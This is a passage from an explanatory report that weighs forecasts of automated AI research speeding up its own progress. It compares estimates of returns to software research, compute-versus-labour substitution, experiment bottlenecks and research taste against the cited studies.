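Genome sequencing looks like a stronger candidate. The Human Genome Project took 13 years, and a modern machine can sequence a person's genome in about a day. But sequencing is also just one step in biology and medicine. According to MIT Sloan, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020; this Jones is Charles, not Benjamin) found that the productivity of drug research, measured by approved drugs, fell by 3.5% a year, although much of the period came before cheap sequencing. Bloom and colleagues considered sequencing as a separate case, but explain in their slides that they couldn't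 measure how much research had gone into it.

Computer chips come closest to a technology that speeds up its own development, since engineers use each generation to help design the next. Yet even as chips improved enormously, their density kept doubling at the same pace, about every two years, and Bloom and colleagues found that this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

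None of these cases is a whole research process that became hundreds of times faster. That supports the sceptics, but less than it might seem to. A progress multiplier compares the actual pace of research with the pace people could manage unaided, and the historical record contains only the actual pace. Engineers could hardly lay out a modern chip without software, so computers may have given chip design a very large multiplier even though its pace never rose.

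In all these examples, people still did much of the work. Jones estimates from such cases, and from a study of hundreds of fields, that research tasks typically combine somewhat like the harmonic mean described earlier. In his model, if AI became infinitely good at a quarter of the tasks that people now do, and at everything machines already do, progress per dollar would be at most 4 times as fast. With nine tenths of the human tasks automated, the limit is 225 times. His model therefore predicts small gains from partial automation, like those seen in the past, but allows enormous gains when almost nothing is left for people to do. He says this might happen in pure mathematics and software design, but that the need for experiments would prevent it in drug development and particle physics.

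### How far to discount the forecasts

A sceptic can reasonably discount the large factors much more than the small ones. Suppose a year's progress takes people 2,000 working hours, and someone gives even odds that the forecasts have overlooked an obstacle that would add ten hours to the AI's time. At a claimed speedup of 25, the same progress would then take the AI 85 hours on average instead of 80, which is still 23.5 times as fast as people. At a speedup of 2,000, it would take 6 hours instead of 1, which is only 333 times as fast. A vague suspicion that something is missing is therefore enough to make 2,000 a poor central estimate, but it is a weak objection to 25. Anyone who finds 25 incredible needs a specific reason, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments.

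Doubting a 2,000-fold speedup also doesn't justify much confidence that takeoff will be slow. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, getting from a superhuman coder to superintelligence takes 118 years of human work. If they overlooked ten hours of work in each of those years that AI can't speed up, the highest multiplier would fall by more than 90%, but this would add only about seven months to the nine that their medians imply. Superintelligence would still arrive within a year and a half of the superhuman coder.

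## Whether better AI outruns the growing difficulty of new ideas

Automated research could start very fast and then slow down, even if nothing else got in its way, because each improvement in software makes the next one harder to find. It keeps accelerating only if the AI workforce grows quickly enough to make up for the added difficulty.

In the growth equation dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ, A is software quality and E is research effort. Under full automation, E rises in proportion to A. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate of A by 2^λ because the research workforce is larger, and divides it by 2^β because new ideas are harder to find. Progress therefore accelerates if r = λ/β is above 1.

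Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, make the same point with a toy model. One AI writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. If instead each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and infinitely many of them would fit into eight months. Doublings get faster only if each needs less than twice as many papers as the one before. The number of times software doubles whenever total research effort doubles, r, is about 0.63 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

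The assumption that E rises in proportion to A may not hold. It holds exactly if A measures how efficiently a company can run an AI of a given ability. But most estimates of r for AI use training efficiency, and companies largely use gains in training efficiency to build more capable AI, not to run more copies. Chan and colleagues therefore have to assume that a gain in ability is worth a proportional number of extra researchers, which they call potentially questionable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that models of this kind imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. That is hard to believe, and if no number of mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one, improvements in ability could speed up the loop more than the equation allows.

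### Estimating r from past progress

The same equation should describe human researchers, so forecasters can estimate r before anyone has automated anything. Suppose that software efficiency and the number of researchers both grow exponentially. The growth rate of A can stay constant only if the extra researchers exactly offset the harder ideas, which means that λ times the growth rate of E equals β times the growth rate of A. Rearranging gives

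r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of E).

For example, the efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled about every 9 months between 2012 and 2022, while the number of authors publishing on the subject doubled about every 13 months. Dividing 13 by 9 gives an r of about 1.45.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calls this the naive method and uses Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, to show how badly it can mislead. Stockfish's developers measure how much stronger each update makes it, which gave the study 255 data points instead of a single average. Efficiency, measured by the extra computing power that would have produced the same gains in strength, grew by 55% a year. Research effort, measured by the number of tests the project ran each day on proposed changes, grew by 23% a year, so the naive estimate of r is 2.4. Fitting the whole equation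 to the data, with an allowance for random jumps in progress, gave 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The naive ratio is reliable only once both quantities are growing steadily, which was not yet true of Stockfish.

Other fields have no such detailed record. For four of them, the study starts with a wide range of possible values, with 90% of the probability between 0.03 and 37, and narrows it using one data point per field, the average rate of progress. It measures research effort by counting paper authors.

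| Field | What became more efficient | Median r | 90% interval | Naive estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Training | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Use of training data | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| Solvers for logic problems, 1997–2018 | Running the program | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Running the program | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

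The medians for the two AI fields are close to the naive estimates, as expected, because you can't tell from a single average whether growth was steady. An estimate based on such an average can be far off. For Stockfish, the naive estimate was almost three times too high, and an error of that size would bring computer vision down from 1.44 to about 0.5. There is no particular reason to expect the same error in every field, and a naive estimate could also be too low.

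Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the study, gives the most weight to Stockfish, which has the best data, and treats the result as weak evidence against a runaway loop. Stockfish's r also describes how efficiently a program runs, which is the kind of efficiency the equation requires. However, the number of tests depends on computing power as well as people, so 0.83 is not a clean estimate of the returns to labour. It is also only slightly more than one standard error below 1.

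Chan and colleagues rely on newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who applied the same method in 2025 to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central values range from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, starts just above the threshold of 1. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend below it, so progress in those fields could well fizzle out.

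Eth and Davidson start with Epoch AI's figures for r and adjust them by judgement. They raise r to between 1 and 4 to include kinds of progress the figures leave out, then lower it to between about 0.5 and 2 because computing power would no longer be growing. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses an r of 1.25 for software and cites the same Epoch AI study. Their agreement is weak confirmation because the numbers come largely from the same few data points.

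### Seventeen months, six years or never

Chan and colleagues base their figure of 17 months for a tenfold faster pace on Ho and Whitfill's estimates. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. The growth rate has to rise tenfold, which takes log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine. They take 4.5 months for the first doubling, from a recent estimate of how fast software is making training more efficient, and add up the series:

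4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Now suppose r is 0.9, well inside two of Ho and Whitfill's three intervals. If β stays at 1.01, λ is 0.91 and each doubling takes 7% longer than the last. After 17 months, software has doubled about 3.5 times instead of 8.5, and progress is about a fifth slower than at the start. The table compares these cases with two others. In every case, the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

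| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Pace after 17 months | Time until progress is 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 10 times the start | 17 months |
| 1.06 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 97% | 1.15 times | about 10 years |
| 0.91 | 1.01 | 0.90 | 107% | 0.78 times | never |
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 1.39 | 94% | 1.3 times | about 6 years |

If r is just above 1, say 1.05, progress accelerates forever in theory, but so slowly that software would have to improve by a factor of about 10^20 before the pace rose tenfold. Software would almost certainly reach some limit first, so in practice an r of 1.05 would behave much more like 0.9 than like 1.39.

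The last row has the same r as the first but uses a λ of 0.3, the median in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. This lengthens the time from 17 months to six years and requires a trillionfold improvement in software along the way. Erdil and colleagues explain why past data are so little help in estimating λ and β separately. When research effort and software efficiency both grow exponentially, the data determine only the ratio of λ to β, so a high λ with a high β fits as well as a low λ with a low β. In their analysis of the whole US economy, productivity and research effort rose so closely together that 66 years of data were worth about three independent observations for telling λ and β apart. For computer vision, their 90% interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.02.

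A λ of 1.40 is also odd, because most models put λ below 1. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6. The 17-month figure is therefore better read as an example of what an r of 1.39 could mean than as a forecast.

The calculation is conservative in another respect, though, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out the jump in speed when a huge AI workforce replaces a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson suggest that this jump would cut the doubling time to roughly a month or two. If the first doubling took one month, every time in the table would shrink to less than a quarter of its length, and the 17 months would become less than four.

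After such a jump, software would improve quickly for a while even if each doubling took longer than the last. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about 30-fold in just under a year, which they compare very roughly to the current yearly improvement from software and hardware together. With an r of 3, the four doublings after the first take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. The value of r matters less in the first few months after automation than it does later.

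### Which way the estimates are wrong

The most serious problem is that computing power grew at the same time as the number of researchers. Using the ratio of software growth to author growth means attributing all of the progress to people, including any that came from running more and larger experiments. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, as one would expect if software research depended on better hardware. If it does, the effective r with a fixed stock of chips would be lower than the historical one.

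Ho and Whitfill also estimated r with computing power counted as an input. They combined the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing budget between 2022 and 2025, weighting each by its share of research spending. The combined input grew slightly faster than software efficiency, which implies an r of about 0.95. OpenAI probably grew faster than the wider field whose ideas it uses, so the true figure could be higher. But the return to labour alone would be lower than this combined return to labour and computing power.

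Some algorithms also become more valuable as training runs get larger. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of small language model at a range of sizes: a modern transformer, a transformer without the main improvements made since 2017, and an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced. The two transformers improved with scale at nearly the same rate, but the LSTM improved at a clearly different rate. The improvements that help equally at every size had a small combined effect.

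An advantage that grows with scale looks like continuing software progress even when nobody invents anything. Suppose, for illustration, that the transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grows as the 0.2 power of training compute. A thousandfold increase in compute then makes the advantage about four times as large, which would count as two doublings in a historical estimate of software progress, even though the transformer dates from 2017. With a fixed stock of chips, those doublings would stop. Eth and Davidson also suggest that researchers may have been picking the easy ideas at each new scale of hardware. If so, returns would diminish more steeply once the scale stopped changing.

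Gundlach and colleagues experimented on models of at most 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so their results don't show how much of the progress in today's largest models depends on scale. But they give a concrete reason to think that historical estimates of r are too high for a company with fixed hardware.

The estimates may also be too low. Most of them cover only pretraining and leave out fine-tuning, better prompts and the software tools around a model. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which single innovations of this kind often improved performance in a particular area as much as using more than five times the training compute would, and occasionally as much as using about 100 times. They argue that including such gains could raise r by up to a factor of two, and that including new abilities, which efficiency figures don't fully measure, could plausibly double it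 again. These are rough guesses, and the two may overlap, since better fine-tuning is one way models gain new abilities.

An error in the measured rate of progress changes r by the same proportion. An Epoch AI analysis of language models up to 2023, which Eth and Davidson also cite, found that training efficiency doubled about every 8 months, with a 95% interval from 5 to 14 months. With the estimate of research effort unchanged, replacing 8 months with 5 would multiply r by 1.6, and replacing it with 14 would multiply it by 0.57. An estimate of 1.4 would then range from about 0.8 to 2.2, which includes values on both sides of the threshold.

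Author counts could bias r in either direction. A narrow count misses work in neighbouring fields, such as the computer vision research that produced the residual connections now used in language models, while a broad count includes many people whose work has nothing to do with the progress being measured. Narrow counts tend to grow faster in a new field because they start from almost nothing, and faster growth in the input lowers the estimate of r. Counting authors also gives a student's first paper the same weight as the invention of the transformer.

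Researchers also don't choose their fields at random. They may move into a field because progress there has become easy, so that the data exaggerate how much the extra people helped, or because it has become hard and important, so that the data understate it. Erdil and his co-authors looked for a way to separate cause from effect in the Stockfish data but did not find one. For the US economy, their statistical test could not rule out that research effort, as usually measured, has no effect on productivity. It is more likely that the measure is poor than that research is useless, and author counts may be no better.

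For a company with fixed hardware, the most important of these biases seem to be the growth of computing power and the algorithms that depend on scale. Both make historical estimates of r too high, so a value near 1 is more plausible than the estimate of 1.9 for language models suggests. These biases don't show that r is below 1, because gains outside pretraining offset them by an amount nobody has measured well.

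### When the workforce grows a hundredfold

Economists developed the equation for whole economies, which change slowly. In the US data that Erdil and his co-authors used, research effort grew by about 5% a year and productivity by 1.4%. At 5% a year, research effort takes about 90 years to grow a hundredfold. If AI software doubled every 4.5 months, an automated workforce would grow that much in two and a half years, or sooner if the doubling sped up. Computer vision is a closer precedent, but the number of authors in that field would still take about seven years to grow a hundredfold.

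The number of researchers has never quickly grown a hundredfold, so past data give little evidence about whether such an increase would bring 100^λ times the progress or run into a ceiling. Two formulas can therefore fit the past equally well but give completely different answers for an intelligence explosion.

Trammell's limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once is one such ceiling. If r is below 1, progress on fixed inputs fizzles out regardless of this limit, but if r is above 1, the limit means an explosion is no longer certain. His objection therefore lowers the probability of sustained acceleration for any given estimate of r.

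Growth in ability could push the other way. The number of human researchers has grown, but the best of them have not become many times more able, so the historical data contain almost no information about a workforce in which every member keeps improving. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* divides the loop into two parts, the growing share of research tasks that AI can do and the growing amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Each part has its own ratio of measurable progress to research effort. This describes what AI companies are doing better than a single count of researchers does, but it requires two uncertain estimates instead of one.

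### Feedback between fields

All of these estimates treat AI software as a closed loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in each field of research helps the others. Better software provides more AI researchers to design chips, and better chips run more AI researchers to improve software. Higher output also pays for more research and computing power, which creates a financial loop. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop is.

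A simplified version with two fields shows how this can happen. Suppose that the supply of AI labour is proportional to software quality times hardware quality, and that AI does a share a of the research in a field. If AI and human work combine as a product of powers, as labour and compute do in Redwood Research's formula, a 1% rise in AI labour raises research effort in that field by a%. This eventually improves the field's technology by a × r percent. Adding the two fields together, growth accelerates if

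(a × r for software) + (a × r for hardware) > 1.

If AI does all software research and r for software is 0.8, progress from software alone would slow down. But hardware has historically had much higher returns. Estimates that Eth and Davidson quote, but think may be too high, put r at about 7 for computing in general and 5 for graphics chips. If AI also does 5% of hardware research and r there is 5, hardware adds 0.25 and brings the total to 1.05, which is above the 1 needed for progress to accelerate.

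The full model has more fields and gives similar results. In a simple simulation, automating all of software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere makes the growth formula reach infinity within six years. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also find, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, that automating 13% of tasks in every part of the economy would be enough for explosive growth. Automating a task in hardware research moves the economy about ten times as far toward the threshold as automating one in the production of final goods.

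The 13% figure looks very low, partly because it rests on the assumption that plentiful AI work can make up for a shortage of human work on the remaining tasks. Where it can't, those tasks increasingly limit growth as AI labour becomes abundant. Davidson and colleagues expect such bottlenecks to be important, and show that AI can overcome them only if it keeps taking over new tasks quickly enough. They add that growth near the threshold could take many decades to become extreme, even if it is technically explosive.

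The wider loop matters mostly if software improvements can't sustain an intelligence explosion on their own. If r for software turns out to be slightly below 1, better chips and more investment could still make AI progress accelerate, but only as fast as companies can design the chips, build the factories and install the hardware.

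## Whether experiments and computing power cap the speedup

An AI company has to test its ideas on the chips it already has until new ones arrive. Researchers usually can't tell by reasoning alone whether a new architecture or a different mix of training data will help, so they train models with and without the change and compare the results. These experiments take up most of their computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

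Suppose a company's chips can run 100 experiments a week, and the company replaces its thousand researchers with a million AI researchers. They can propose a thousand times as many ideas, but the company can still test only 100 a week. The AI researchers may choose better experiments and waste less computing power. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the sceptics' argument that these gains end once the experiments are as good as they can be, and that progress then slows because each discovery takes more experiments than the last.

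AIs that do research also need chips to run on, so a company with fixed hardware has to divide its chips between running these AIs and running experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves both this choice and the limits from experiments to future research.

### What unlimited researchers could achieve

Economists use the constant-elasticity production function to describe how well one input can replace another. For research it is

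R = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

R is research effort, K is experiment compute and L is labour, all as multiples of today's levels. The weight γ sets how much compute matters relative to labour. σ is the elasticity of substitution. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. At σ = 0, the company needs compute and labour in fixed proportions. At σ = 1, the function becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), the form of Redwood Research's formula.

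If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks to zero as labour grows without limit. With compute fixed at 1, research effort then approaches a ceiling, which is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) if labour and compute have equal weights.

| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 1 million times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
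| 0.9 | 7.5 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |

Even without a ceiling, large factors require far more labour. At σ = 1, where there is no ceiling, 250 times the research effort takes 62,500 times the labour. At σ = 0.9, where the ceiling is 512, it takes about five billion times the labour, so research effort would in practice stay far below the ceiling.

Small differences in σ therefore determine which forecasts are possible. With equal weights, research effort can increase 25-fold only if σ is above 0.82, 250-fold only if it is above 0.89, and 2,000-fold only if it is above 0.92. The weights matter almost as much. If compute has a weight of two thirds instead of one half, the ceiling at σ = 0.9 drops from 512-fold to 38-fold. The progress multiplier is lower still if doubling research effort less than doubles progress.

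Nobody knows σ for AI research nearly this precisely. An often-cited estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7, which would cap research effort at about 5 times today's. Estimates from the wider economy run from roughly 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the cap between 2 and 100 times today's effort. The AI Futures Model uses about 0.87 and treats 1 as plausible. In a research note for METR, Kwa assumes 1. Lifland had told him this implied, implausibly, that a fixed number of people with unlimited compute would make unlimited progress. Kwa didn't find that so implausible, because he thought developers with infinite compute would reach superintelligence within days or weeks and could then find algorithms that would otherwise take people billions of years to find.

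Kwa also argued that the choice between σ = 1 and σ = 0.87 hardly affects his forecast, because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in the period he models. This is roughly right, since 100 times the labour raises research effort 10-fold at σ = 1 and about 7-fold at σ = 0.87. But multipliers in the hundreds require much larger changes in the ratio, and for those changes the two values give very different results.

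### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from what companies buy. They collected yearly figures on staff, wages, computing power and its price for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If companies can easily substitute computing power for researchers, they should have bought much more of it per employee, and the strength of their response to the price change gives an estimate of σ.

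They found a σ of 2.58. At that value labour readily makes up for missing compute, and research effort has no ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ using frontier experiments instead of raw compute, because researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about frontier models as those models grow. They measured frontier experiments as research compute divided by the compute used to train the company's new models. With this measure, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

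The answers are opposite because training runs grew so quickly. A single computation became cheaper, but an experiment at frontier scale became more expensive, and its price rose faster than wages. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, which suggests that they couldn't easily substitute researchers for it.

Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third as large as training compute, a ratio that one news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. But the estimate of 90% for experiments implies that research compute was nine times as large as training compute at the same company that year. Using the wrong ratio does not affect the estimates if the true ratio was constant. However, assuming a constant ratio fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, and Whitfill and Wu warn that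 this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of their equation, so the equation's very close fit to the data is weak evidence that it is correct.

The first estimate is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, σ dropped from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but a σ of 0.89 is below 1 and, with equal weights, would cap research effort at about 325 times today's level. Its standard error is 0.10, so it doesn't rule out a σ of 1 or more, which would mean no cap. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

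The main disagreement is whether experiments have to grow along with frontier models. Suppose a test is informative only if it uses at least 1% of the compute of a frontier run. When frontier runs grow tenfold, the smallest informative test does too, so ten times the chips can run only as many tests as before. More efficient algorithms don't help, because, as Chan and colleagues point out, they reduce the compute needed for tests and frontier runs by the same proportion. If tiny tests remain informative, neither problem arises.

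### Why a loop without a ceiling can still fizzle out

Whitfill and Wu also worked out when software progress would keep accelerating with fixed chips. In terms of r, the returns to research effort, the condition depends on σ:

- If σ is above 1, r must be above 1, as in models that ignore compute.
- If σ equals 1, r multiplied by the weight of labour must be above 1.
- If σ is below 1, research effort eventually hits its ceiling, so progress keeps accelerating only if new ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, since human researchers alone could then set off an explosion.

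The middle case reverses the conclusion from most estimates of r. Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9, put the weight of compute at about two thirds. They based this on compute's share of research spending, which they guess is 59 to 75%. This share indicates the weight if companies spend their budgets well, dividing them among inputs according to how much each contributes. Labour then has a weight of about one third, which reduces the returns that matter for a software explosion to between 0.4 and 0.6. Because these returns are below 1, each doubling of software takes longer than the last.

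This is a serious problem for forecasts of sustained acceleration, though it doesn't rule it out. With Redwood Research's labour weight of 0.55, an r of 1.9 falls to 1.05, barely above the threshold of 1, and an r of 1.2 falls to 0.66. Ho and Whitfill divide their estimates for language models by three, which leaves the top of their range, 3.2, just above 1. Spending shares also describe how companies do research today, and may be a poor guide once labour is thousands of times more plentiful.

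Returns below 1 also allow a large initial jump. With a labour weight of one third, a thousandfold increase in labour makes research 10 times as productive at first.

### Smaller, cheaper and cleaner experiments

Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note, thinks the scarce input is experiments, not compute. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A software explosion would then increase the supply of both experiments and researchers, so no essential input would stay fixed.

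One reply is that experiments at a given ability become less informative as the frontier moves on. Davidson answers that the number of near-frontier experiments has already fallen without slowing software progress. For ten years, training runs grew faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so those chips could support fewer runs of frontier size. This is good evidence against a σ close to zero, which would also have prevented AI labour from producing the speedups of 2026. It is weaker evidence against a σ of 0.8, because the number of researchers was rising quickly at the same time and may have made up for some of the loss. A growing share of the chips also went to a few leading companies, so the number of near-frontier experiments they could run probably fell less.

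Researchers already learn a lot from small runs by training a series of small models, measuring how performance improves with size, and extending the curve to sizes they haven't tried. Whitfill and Wu include this in their formula as a multiplier on the number of experiments. If runs with a thousandth of frontier compute are informative enough, a company can do a thousand times as many. But a constant multiplier changes neither their estimate of σ nor their conditions for an explosion, because the company gains the factor of a thousand only once and is then limited by compute again. AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolation to escape the limit, so that runs with a millionth of frontier compute are eventually informative enough.

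It isn't clear that small experiments can identify the ideas that most improve large models. Gundlach and his co-authors estimate that pretraining algorithms improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 at small scale. Someone who judged ideas by their benefit in small models would have undervalued many of the best ones. However, they found this difference by training only tiny models. Small runs can reveal an advantage that grows with size if researchers look at the trend across sizes.

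Better execution would also help, but each gain is limited by the amount of waste there is to remove. If bugs ruin a fifth of a company's experiments, eliminating the bugs yields 1.25 times as many useful results. If the company can stop every run halfway because the outcome is already clear, it can run twice as many experiments.

Davidson's broadest argument is that AI needs only one good way to speed up progress. Some improvements, such as better software tools around a model, don't require expensive experiments, and companies will shift their efforts towards whatever makes the best use of abundant labour. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this can fail. If two processes use equal amounts of compute and AI can improve only one of them, Amdahl's law limits the model to at most twice its original efficiency. Progress on that process produces a spurt of growth, which ends unless AI starts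 to improve the other one too.

Davidson thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He has good reasons to put little weight on the estimates from the rest of the economy. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, and they don't cover workers who become smarter or think faster. His reasons for the range are weaker. He finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress less than 10 times, and somewhat implausible that the speedup would be less than 30 times. He formed this view partly by asking AI researchers what they could do with abundant labour, but it is still a judgement about the question in dispute.

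He also concludes that compute is unlikely to block an explosion in its early stages. That may be right, but limited compute could still make those stages much slower. At σ = 0.83, a thousandfold increase in labour raises research effort about 10-fold, compared with 32-fold at σ = 1. In 2025 he tentatively estimated a 10 to 40% chance that software alone would raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

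### Research taste

The ceilings above apply to ordinary labour, such as more copies of the same researcher. Better research taste, or skill at choosing experiments, raises these ceilings because it acts like extra compute in the production function. If it makes every experiment q times as valuable, K becomes qK and the ceiling rises by the same factor. With q = 100, the ceiling rises from 2 to 200 at σ = 0.5, and from 16 to 1,600 at σ = 0.8. The AI Futures Model treats taste similarly, by multiplying the rate at which a company runs experiments by the taste of the researchers who choose them.

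Greenblatt thinks q could be this large. In his discussion with Newman, he estimated that much better taste and perfect implementation could make a fixed amount of compute more than 100 times as useful. He guessed that the best employee of an AI company uses compute about 10 times as well as the median one. Squaring this, as Kokotajlo and Lifland do for an AI with twice that lead, gives 100. Greenblatt said this extrapolation looks quite aggressive but considered it reasonable because the gains don't seem to slow down within the human range.

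The result is very sensitive to the first guess because the method squares it. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey of eight researchers, the median-to-best factor was 3.25 for taste alone, which gives about 10 instead of 100, and 6.25 for all abilities together, which gives 39. Differences between colleagues also reflect more than skill, since the researchers with the best reputations often get more chips and better collaborators, and some of them were lucky.

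There is slight evidence that gains continue at the same rate up to the top of the human range. The AI Futures Project asked 12 people how much taste varies among researchers. Their median answers implied that a given step in ability was worth about as much between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. But these are opinions, and they cover only the distance from the median researcher to the best. Greenblatt's estimate extends the trend for twice that distance, where there are no researchers to observe.

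If better taste only meant skipping useless experiments, a hundredfold gain would require the best researchers to be wasting 99% of their compute. That seems too much, so most of the gain would have to come from having better ideas to test. Past progress suggests that there is some room for this. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the compute needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700. A researcher in 2019 who had known which ideas would work could have skipped nearly all the experiments in between. But an AI won't have hindsight, and some of those ideas were probably impossible to pick out without the earlier experiments.

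A factor of 10 from taste is therefore plausible for an AI well beyond the best people, and a factor of 100 is a guess. The difference matters most when σ is low. At σ = 0.8, a factor of 10 raises the ceiling to 160, which is enough for a 25-fold speedup but not a 250-fold one. A factor of 100 allows a 250-fold speedup but not a 2,000-fold one.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know σ by asking how much research effort rises when AI gets slightly better. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress speeds up without any growth in the workforce or computing power, is a product of three quantities:

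(returns to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs, including compute, have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and estimate the last quantity at 6.5. With these values, the product exceeds 1 if each additional point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%.

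To see how close AI was to the 15% threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI added almost nothing to productivity at the start of that period. For the end, they use a survey in which Anthropic employees credited Claude with a fourfold gain, which works out to 9% per point. Reaching 15% would have required a more than ninefold gain. They conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but was getting stronger.

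They call the calculation very rough, and it could be wrong in either direction. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it describes people's productivity, while research effort also depends on compute. But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase in the gain per point. If the whole gain had come in the last eight points, each would have raised productivity by 19%, which is above the threshold. The threshold also depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. They list one estimate of tenfold improvement a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still tripled, this would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already have passed it.

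Passing the threshold wouldn't guarantee a long acceleration. If experiments limit research, each further point of capability adds less to research effort, and the product can fall below 1 again. Training compute could have the same effect even if experiments didn't limit research. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute times algorithmic quality, but quality above the level of training compute adds nothing. With training compute at 100, improving the algorithms from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. After that, better algorithms don't raise capability until the company has more training compute.

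### Data

Data probably limits the loop less than computing power does, because thousands of experiments can share the same data while each one occupies chips. Davidson, writing for Forethought, makes this point and adds that part of software progress is learning as much from less data.

The more serious concern is that better data may account for much of what forecasters count as algorithmic progress. Companies have filtered out poor text, which is probably a one-time gain, and paid experts to write demonstrations. Once AI has overtaken the experts, it has to make better examples itself. That takes compute, so the supply of good data then depends partly on the supply of chips.

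Davidson notes that data in many areas is already close to the quality of the best human work. He thinks it is plausible that progress in those areas hasn't slowed, and if so, the delay from making better data is probably small. An AI can also learn from examples it makes itself more easily in AI research than in most fields, because it can change a program, run it and measure the result within the data centre. Chan and colleagues point out that biology and similar fields may have to rely on slower and more expensive feedback from the physical world.

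## What has been measured inside AI companies

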